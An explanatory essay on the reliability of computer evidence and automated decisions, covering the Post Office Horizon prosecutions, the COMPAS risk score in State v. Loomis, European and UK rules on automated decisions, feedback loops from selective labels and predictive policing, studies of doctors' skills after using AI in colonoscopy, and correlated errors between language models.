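A large program can fail in ways that a speedometer rarely does. A reader commenting on Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* recalls a bug that made dates wrong by 100 years in a mainframe system they had worked on. It appeared only when 29 February fell on a working day, so nobody properly identified it until 1996, although the software dated from the early 1980s. Tests on any other day would not have revealed it.

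### Why subpostmasters couldn't rebut the presumption

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, as the law was changing. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon's figures. In most of the cases, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

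Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should have £12,000 and the subpostmaster counts £9,000. She or an assistant may have stolen the missing £3,000, someone may have made a mistake, or Horizon may have recorded a payment twice. She can recount the money and look through her receipts. But Fujitsu holds the full transaction data and the records of known faults, and she can't get them without the Post Office's help.

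In theory, she doesn't need much to rebut the presumption. The Ministry of Justice explains that once someone shows the software *may* not have been working correctly, whoever relies on it has to prove that it was. In practice, her defence could go like this:

1. She says that she took nothing and suspects the computer.
2. The only sign of a fault she can point to is the shortfall, which the prosecutor treats as evidence of theft.
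3. She asks for the fault records, and the prosecutor replies that the request is too vague or too expensive, or that there are no relevant faults.
4. Without the records, her expert can only describe faults that might have happened, and the prosecutor calls this speculation.

Seema Misra was in much the same position. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £75,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more Horizon data, and her expert was left to suggest possible faults, while a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a report, which the defence never saw, about a fault that had caused errors in some branches' accounts. The fault was in a newer version of Horizon than the one behind her shortfall, but the report would have helped her expert argue that such faults were real. Arbuthnot told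 the House of Lords that Misra went to prison eight weeks pregnant, on her son's tenth birthday.

#### Reliable software and innocent defendants

Software can be reliable on average and still produce unreliable prosecutions, because a court sees only the branches with shortfalls. Imagine 10,000 branches. In one year, 50 subpostmasters steal, 100 make honest mistakes and software faults create false shortfalls at another 50. The software has caused no false shortfall at 99.5% of branches. But the share of shortfalls that are due to theft is only

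50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

Even if investigators could rule out every honest mistake, the software would have caused half of the remaining shortfalls. So a witness who truthfully says the system works well almost everywhere has told the jury very little about the branch in question.

#### The 2019 judgment

Subpostmasters finally got the fault records by suing together. In a case brought by Alan Bates and more than 500 others, computer experts for both sides could examine Fujitsu's error logs. The High Court judge, Peter Fraser, reviewed the evidence on 29 suspected bugs and ruled in December 2019.

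He found that Horizon's first version, used until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff had remote access and could change a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing. He compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to maintaining that the earth is flat.

The Court of Appeal relied on these findings in April 2021 when it overturned 39 convictions. It concluded that the Post Office had treated each shortfall as a real loss and left the accused to prove that it wasn't, which in effect reversed the burden of proof. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that over 100 people had won appeals by the time Parliament overturned about 900 convictions at once in 2024.

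### Whether the presumption was to blame

The government blames the Post Office's conduct. *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice's press release for its 2025 review, says that the miscarriages of justice were due to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop anyone from misleading a court. *Post Office Scandal*, by a writer who has followed the story for years, supports this view in one respect. As far as the writer knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster.

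Reformers want the party relying on a computer to show that it is reliable before the court accepts its output. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that only evidence from inside the system is likely to rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly, and that the accused usually has no access to that evidence.

Section 69 might not have saved Misra, because the old rule was easy to satisfy. The Post Office could have had the Fujitsu engineer, who was in court anyway, vouch for Horizon. An expert witness who commented on Post Office Scandal remembers a famous case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer.

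A conviction from the 1990s also complicates the case for restoring section 69. Patricia Owen ran a branch that used Capture, a program some branches had before Horizon, and a court convicted her of stealing £6,000 in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent her case to the Court of Appeal. If Capture's figures helped convict her, section 69 didn't keep them out of evidence.

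But the two explanations are harder to separate than the government suggests. If a judge starts by assuming that the computer worked, a request for its error logs seems speculative. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which the ministry had requested, notes that judges often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute. The presumption can therefore weaken disclosure even if nobody mentions it in court. A new rule would help more if it made prosecutors hand over fault records than if it let them call a witness to say that the computer was working properly.

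Disclosure may itself soon depend on software. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans for police to use AI to sort and summarise the material they gather. An average fraud case now contains over four million documents, too many for anyone to read. If the software did not flag an error log as relevant, the defence might never learn that the log existed.

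### What followed the call for evidence

The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of fraud detection programs, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. The lawyer Sam De Silva told the Law Gazette that this distinction might be tricky, because even a simple electronic device may contain a layer of software.

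PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project based at Northumbria University, proposed three levels of scrutiny in its response. Complex probabilistic systems would face the most scrutiny, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules would face the least. The project also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and its experts.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. The main objection, recorded in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), was that almost every criminal case uses some computer evidence, so a change could cause long delays. Ministers in both this government and the last had already made this objection. Baroness Kidron replied that if this evidence is so common, the law can't leave it beyond question. Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal and returned in March with Amendment 21, which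 was meant to meet the objection.

| Rule | If nobody disputes the output | If the defendant disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | The prosecutor must show that the computer worked properly | The same |
| Presumption, since 2000 | The court accepts it | The defendant must find evidence of a possible fault, and the prosecutor must then prove that the computer worked |
| Amendment 21 | The court accepts it | The court must be satisfied that the output is reliable, unless nobody could reasonably challenge it |

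Amendment 21 would have spared prosecutors from proving that every phone worked, because few defendants dispute the content of their own text messages. Its weak point is the last condition in the table, since in 2010 many judges would probably have said that nobody could reasonably challenge Horizon. A reader of Post Office Scandal called a similar condition in an earlier amendment an obvious loophole.

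The minister, Baroness Levitt, called the amendment extremely important. After meeting her, Arbuthnot thought she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), he read out parts of a letter in which she said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in both countries were still functioning.

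Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March, trusting Levitt to continue the work. New rules could make prosecutors disclose more, but Arbuthnot complained that they would leave the presumption in place, and he asked for changes in civil cases too. The bill became law that spring as the Victims and Courts Act 2026. In September, 17 months after the consultation closed, the ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses.

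The Post Office is opposing appeals by Capture users against their convictions. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, says it isn't clear how far those convictions depended on Capture and that there seems to be other evidence (Flinders, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*). That could be true in some cases, but the convictions are over 25 years old, and Arbuthnot points out that nobody can expect these people to have kept their documents.

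A proposed US federal rule would require anyone who offers a machine's output without an expert witness to show that it meets the reliability standards for expert testimony. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for more work in June 2026. Some critics thought the rule would cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and others feared that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts.

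### A secret score with written warnings

All these rules are about whether a computer worked properly. But risk-score software can work exactly as designed and still mislead a judge. Horizon's figures were claims about money that was or wasn't there, whereas a COMPAS score estimates what a person might do, based on records, a comparison group and cut-off points that people have chosen.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on the use of risk scores in sentencing. Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee the police. His COMPAS scores put him at high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer kept its method secret.

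The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the information used to produce the scores, since it came from public records and his own answers. It also relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

Loomis could check the inputs but not the score itself, because he couldn't find out how much each arrest counted. The Houston teachers had a similar complaint about secrecy but did better in court, perhaps because their scores could lead almost directly to dismissal. The court in Loomis's case treated the score as one factor among several.

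It did set limits. A judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, though it can help show whether the person could live safely under supervision in the community. That is a very fine distinction, because a judge who decides that someone can't safely stay in the community will probably choose prison. Any report that includes the scores must also carry written warnings:

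- The developer's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how COMPAS weighs the factors.
- The scores describe groups, so they can't identify a particular person as high risk.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS may wrongly rate more minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developer designed it for decisions after sentencing, such as those about treatment and supervision.

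These are good reasons for doubt, but the wording is the same for every defendant. A judge who has read the warnings 50 times knows that some scores are wrong, but not which ones. The warnings also give no guidance on how much less weight to give a score, so one judge could reasonably ignore it and another could note the warnings and use the score as before.

### European rights against automated decisions

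Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

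The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a bank can have an employee sign the refusal and then say that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor Schufa score. Schufa told the applicant the score and roughly how scoring worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

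If Schufa was right, nobody had to explain the score, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how Schufa had calculated it and Schufa hadn't decided anything. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

Applying this test elsewhere will be harder, because a court can't tell from a high refusal rate alone whether a bank's staff are deferring to the score. It would also need to know what else the staff looked at and whether they had time to read it.

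In February 2025 the same court ruled on how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found them not creditworthy. The court said that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. A company can't meet this requirement just by handing over a complicated formula, but it may be able to meet it by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

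An explanation like that would help the electrician whose bank refused him a loan, because he would learn that disproving the two missed payments would probably get him the loan.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the court ruled that a company can't simply refuse on this ground. It has to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. This lets someone independent examine the secret even if the individual can't, an option Loomis never had.

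#### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now automate most kinds of significant decision if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

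Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no *meaningful human involvement* in making it, so a caseworker just clicking "approve" shouldn't count. Ministers can make further regulations about what is meaningful, which lets them update the standard as technology changes but also lower it without passing another Act.

These safeguards would probably not help the 60-year-old woman whose Universal Credit advance the DWP model flagged. A caseworker made the decision without seeing a score, and that looks like meaningful human involvement.

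### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation that used such a system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Another article requires organisations to tell people when they use these systems to make or assist decisions about them, which helps because few people ask about a system they have never heard of.

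| Rule | When it applies | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, or a score largely determines it | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| UK rules since 2026 | There was no meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision used a high-risk system, even if a person made it | An explanation |

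Article 86 therefore covers more decisions than Article 22 but gives people fewer rights. An applicant who learns through Article 86 that a hiring system marked her down for a career gap still needs another law to challenge the rejection.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, disregard or reverse those outputs, and stop the system. Developers must also supply the system in a way that enables its users to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls "automation bias". For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

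These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force that July and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same list of systems, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

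### Whether awareness reduces automation bias

Article 14 requires developers to enable people to be aware of automation bias. It doesn't forbid the bias itself, which would make little sense because people can't stop themselves from making a mistake they don't notice. Whether awareness helps depends on the kind of error.

Training reduced only commission errors in the simulator experiments, and a warning made people check an AI's hiring recommendations more. So awareness can probably help a recruiter question a system's recommendation to reject someone, but it is much less likely to help her find a good candidate the system never showed her.

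Awareness also doesn't remove the other reasons for not checking, such as a caseworker's lack of time and his manager's targets. Another article of the AI Act comes closer to addressing them by requiring organisations to give overseers training, authority and support. If "support" includes enough time to check, this requirement could help more than any warning.

A general warning could also lead operators to reject more correct outputs along with the wrong ones. Regulators could check for this by asking a developer to run a trial, since a training certificate would show only that operators had heard of the bias. The trial would use realistic cases, some with wrong outputs. Half the operators would get the warning, and the developer would report how many right and wrong outputs each group accepted.

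### California and decisions by AI alone

California's legislators have considered how much a human must do before a firing counts as a human decision. A bill they passed in 2025 would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relied mainly on the system, a human reviewer would have had to look at other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October as too broad. A law of September 2026 deals with firing decisions that AI makes alone.

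A rule against AI-only decisions is easy to evade if any human approval is enough. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends firing 40 drivers, and a manager approves the whole list in ten minutes. That leaves 15 seconds per driver, which is not enough time to open a file, let alone find out that one driver missed his deliveries because his van had broken down. The vetoed bill would have required the manager to look at other information, so the driver's lawyer could at least have asked what the manager had looked at.

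## How outputs remove the evidence and skills needed to correct them

Acting on an output can prevent a reviewer from ever getting the information needed to check it. If the bank refuses the electrician his £8,000 loan, nobody will learn whether he would have repaid it, whereas if it lends him the money and he defaults, the mistake will appear in its accounts.

### Refusals that nobody can check

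In machine learning, a *label* is the outcome people want a model to predict, such as whether someone repays a loan. Labels are *selective* when earlier decisions determined whose outcomes anyone could see. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lent to them, and a court sees whether defendants commit another crime while awaiting trial only if a judge released them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of selective labels in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

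Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and accepts 800.

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 800 accepted | 720 | 80 |
| 200 refused | Unknown | Unknown |

The bank knows that 10% of its borrowers defaulted, but the default rate among all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 8%, if everyone it refused would have repaid, to 28%, if none of them would have. The bank also finds out when it lends to someone who defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so its known mistakes can give it a reason to become stricter but never to relax.

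Testing the model on past loans doesn't solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for everyone who applies.

Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately extreme case. In lending terms, everyone would repay, and a very simple model scores applicants on one characteristic that only 10% of them have. If the model starts out even slightly in favour of that characteristic, the bank lends only to the 10%. They all repay, so retraining gives the characteristic as much weight as the model allows, and the bank keeps refusing the other 90%. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have given the characteristic no weight.

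Lenders sometimes fill in the missing outcomes by extrapolating from the people they accepted, a practice known in the industry as "reject inference" (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). This requires accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. A bank that has refused every self-employed applicant with two missed payments has nobody similar to extrapolate from. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include every relevant fact. They propose filling some of the gaps with experts' judgments in cases where the experts consistently agree. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but if every loan officer distrusts the self-employed, their shared prejudice would enter the data as fact.

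### Patrols that produce their own records

Sending police to an area adds to the data, unlike refusing someone, which leaves a gap. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. Each round of patrols finds ten crimes in total, wherever the patrols go. If the police divide patrols in proportion to the records, they can expect to find six crimes in A and four in B. The records then become 66 and 44, which is still 60% and 40%. If they send every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, all ten newly recorded crimes come from A every round.

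| How the police send patrols | Expected records after ten rounds | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 160 and 40 | 80% |

If patrols are proportional to the records, the police never learn that the districts are the same. In the mathematical version by Ensign and colleagues, one officer visits one district each day, chosen by a coin toss weighted by the records. District A's share of the records then drifts until it settles at a random level. If the records start at 60 and 40, that level would usually be between 50% and 70%.

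The loop gets much worse when the districts' real crime rates differ slightly. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for two areas of Oakland, California. The area with more estimated drug use should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but ended up with all of them.

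Those results assume that the police learn only about crimes they discover themselves. Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues conclude that these reports reduce the problem but don't remove it. In their basic model, the reduction is large. With the Oakland figures, and with discovered and reported crimes weighted equally, their formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. But their simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, showed signs of a runaway loop even with reports included.

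For the model to describe a real city, the city's data would have to show several things:

- Officers go where the software sends them.
- Crimes that officers discover make up a large share of the records used for retraining.
- More patrols lead to more recorded crimes, and don't deter enough crime to cancel this out.
- Residents' reports follow the true amount of crime, and don't change with the number of patrols.

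The last condition often fails because people report some crimes much more than others, and report more in some areas. The Oakland work doesn't show whether the other three hold, because it simulated what would happen if the city used PredPol. A police force could find out more by randomly varying patrols between similar districts and comparing its records with a survey of residents about crimes against them.

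Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting this by discarding discovered crimes more often in places that get more patrols. When A gets 60% of patrols, the police keep 40% of the crimes they discover there and 60% of those they discover in B. Six crimes in A and four in B then both count as 2.4, so the records move slowly towards an equal split. However, this method throws away real information, and it may fail if officers don't discover crime at its true rate.

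### Models that change what they predict

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for cases in which a model changes the data that people later use to judge it. A model is *performatively stable* if, once people have responded to it, no other model would do better on the resulting population. Retraining on data from that population therefore leaves the model unchanged.

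Suppose a bank charges borrowers more when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher payments push some of them into default:

Actual default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

If the model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, 15% do. The bank retrains it to predict 15%, and 17.5% default. The next predictions are 17.5% and 18.75%, and they approach 20%, where the prediction and the result match. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this if the population doesn't react too strongly and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. In this example, each percentage point added to the prediction raises the default rate by 0.5 points. If it raised the rate by 1.2 points, the predictions would keep rising.

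At 20% the model is exactly right, yet the bank's own prices cause half of the defaults. Anyone who questioned the model would find that the figures supported it.

The same thing can happen in medicine with worse results. Suppose a hospital gives intensive treatment to 200 patients, half of whom have a certain blood marker. Of the 100 with the marker, 40 survive, compared with 80 of the 100 without it. A model correctly predicts lower survival for patients with the marker, so doctors decide that intensive treatment isn't worthwhile for them. Only 10 of the next 100 such patients survive. Before the change, when a survivor and a patient who died were picked at random, the survivor had the better forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The 30 additional deaths raise that figure to 85%, which makes the model appear to have improved.

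*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) characterises a set of models that harm patients when doctors use them, yet still predict accurately afterwards. It also shows that if a model's probabilities were correct both before and after doctors began using it, the model was useless for their decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes. A helpful model may become less accurate once in use, because patients it identifies as likely to die get better care and survive. A model's accuracy after it comes into use is therefore poor evidence of whether it helped. To find out, a hospital would need to compare patients whose doctors had the forecast with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

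### Whether doctors lose the skill to notice mistakes

Even when the evidence exists, someone needs the skill to recognise it. Bainbridge warned that plant operators lose skills they rarely use. Similarly, a doctor who lets software look for growths might become less able to notice those it misses.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, and the study compared examinations done without it in the three months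 before and the three months after it was introduced.

Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the fall as 6%, but it was about 21% relative to the starting rate.

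The study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

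The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. Different patients or busier days could have lowered both rates. Or the doctors may have become less attentive in general, with the AI only partly making up for this. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

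Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest, in a letter with the same title as the study, that when a tool reliably does one part of the job, doctors may move their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide a definitive answer.

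Later research hasn't confirmed the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted how many found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
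| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. A bad habit could appear while doctors are switching and fade later.

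A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), is closer to the Polish arrangement because the hospital had AI in half of its examination units. It found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, but it covered only one hospital, and ordinary learning during that time could have hidden some loss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A temporary drop in attention is plausible, but there is little evidence so far of a lasting loss of skill.

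### When a second system misses the same errors

An organisation that doubts its staff can check a system may add another system to do it. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of errors and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each misses 10%, the results are:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Share of the first system's misses that the second catches |
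|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second system is still useful because it catches nearly half of the errors the first one misses. But an organisation that assumed the two systems missed errors independently would expect 10 of every 1,000 errors to get past both, when the actual number is 55.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but even models built separately would probably agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company had more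 errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The 60% can't go into the formula as *r* because it describes which wrong answer two models give, not how often both are wrong. These models are also old, but newer ones can still share errors, as they did on the hardest of Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. One question can't measure a correlation, but it means a caseworker who asks a second chatbot about the trip abroad shouldn't treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

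Systems can also share errors because they use the same records. If the electrician's credit file contains another man's missed payments, ten models that use the file will all overestimate his risk. Asking him about the payments would be a better check than adding another model.

### Ways to get the evidence back

The simplest way to find hidden mistakes is a random audit, in which someone investigates a random sample of cases, whatever the output was. The auditors should not see the output until they have reached their own conclusion. An audit can uncover errors that two systems both missed, but it takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 1% of the claims that a fraud model passes are fraudulent, auditors who recognise every fraud will find about three on average in a sample of 300, and there is a 5% chance that the sample will include none. Audits also require honest claimants to answer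 questions and may delay their payments.

Auditors can check facts that already exist, such as whether a tenancy agreement is genuine, but no investigation will show whether someone would have repaid a loan he never received. To find out, a bank has to lend to some of the people it would normally refuse.

Suppose 2,000 applicants a year have a predicted default risk of 34%, like the electrician, and the bank approves 5% of them at random. It earns £1,500 on each repaid loan and loses £3,500 on each default, so it normally stops lending at a risk of 30%.

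| Defaults among the 100 test loans | Result for the bank |
|---|---|
| 34, as predicted | £20,000 loss |
| 20 | £50,000 gain |

If only 20 people default, the true rate for this group is probably between about 13% and 29%, so the bank has good reason to think it has been refusing people it should accept. If 34 default, it has spent £20,000 to learn that the model was about right. The people who default are also left with debt and a worse credit record. The bank could limit this by testing mostly applicants near the threshold, but it would learn little about applicants with much higher predicted risk.

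Random exceptions are much harder to justify when a mistake could cost someone their life, as when a dangerous defendant is released or a report of child abuse goes uninvestigated. Courts can sometimes use existing differences between judges instead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research that compares strict and lenient judges whose cases are assigned more or less at random. The lenient judges' releases show what happens to some defendants whom the strict judges would have detained. This adds no new risk, but it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

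Overrides can also supply missing outcomes if the organisation records them and follows up. When a loan officer approves an applicant the algorithm would have refused, the bank finds out whether he repays. But the officer probably chose him because he seemed promising, so his repayment doesn't show that other refused applicants would have repaid too. When an officer refuses an applicant the algorithm would have approved, the bank doesn't find out whether he would have repaid. The software can easily log both kinds of override automatically, whereas requiring a written justification may discourage overrides, as it seems to have done in Poland's job centres.

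To maintain doctors' skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. If the AI helps, patients examined during this practice lose that benefit. Based on the Norwegian figures, less experienced doctors would find a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight fewer patients if they did 100 examinations without AI. The study found no benefit from AI for experienced doctors.

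Days without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell, so if AI did cause the fall, routine work without it didn't prevent it. Practising on recorded examinations with known growths might work better, because doctors would learn immediately what they had missed and no patient would go without the AI's help. The hospital would have to pay for the doctors' time, and someone would have to establish the right answers without relying on the same AI.
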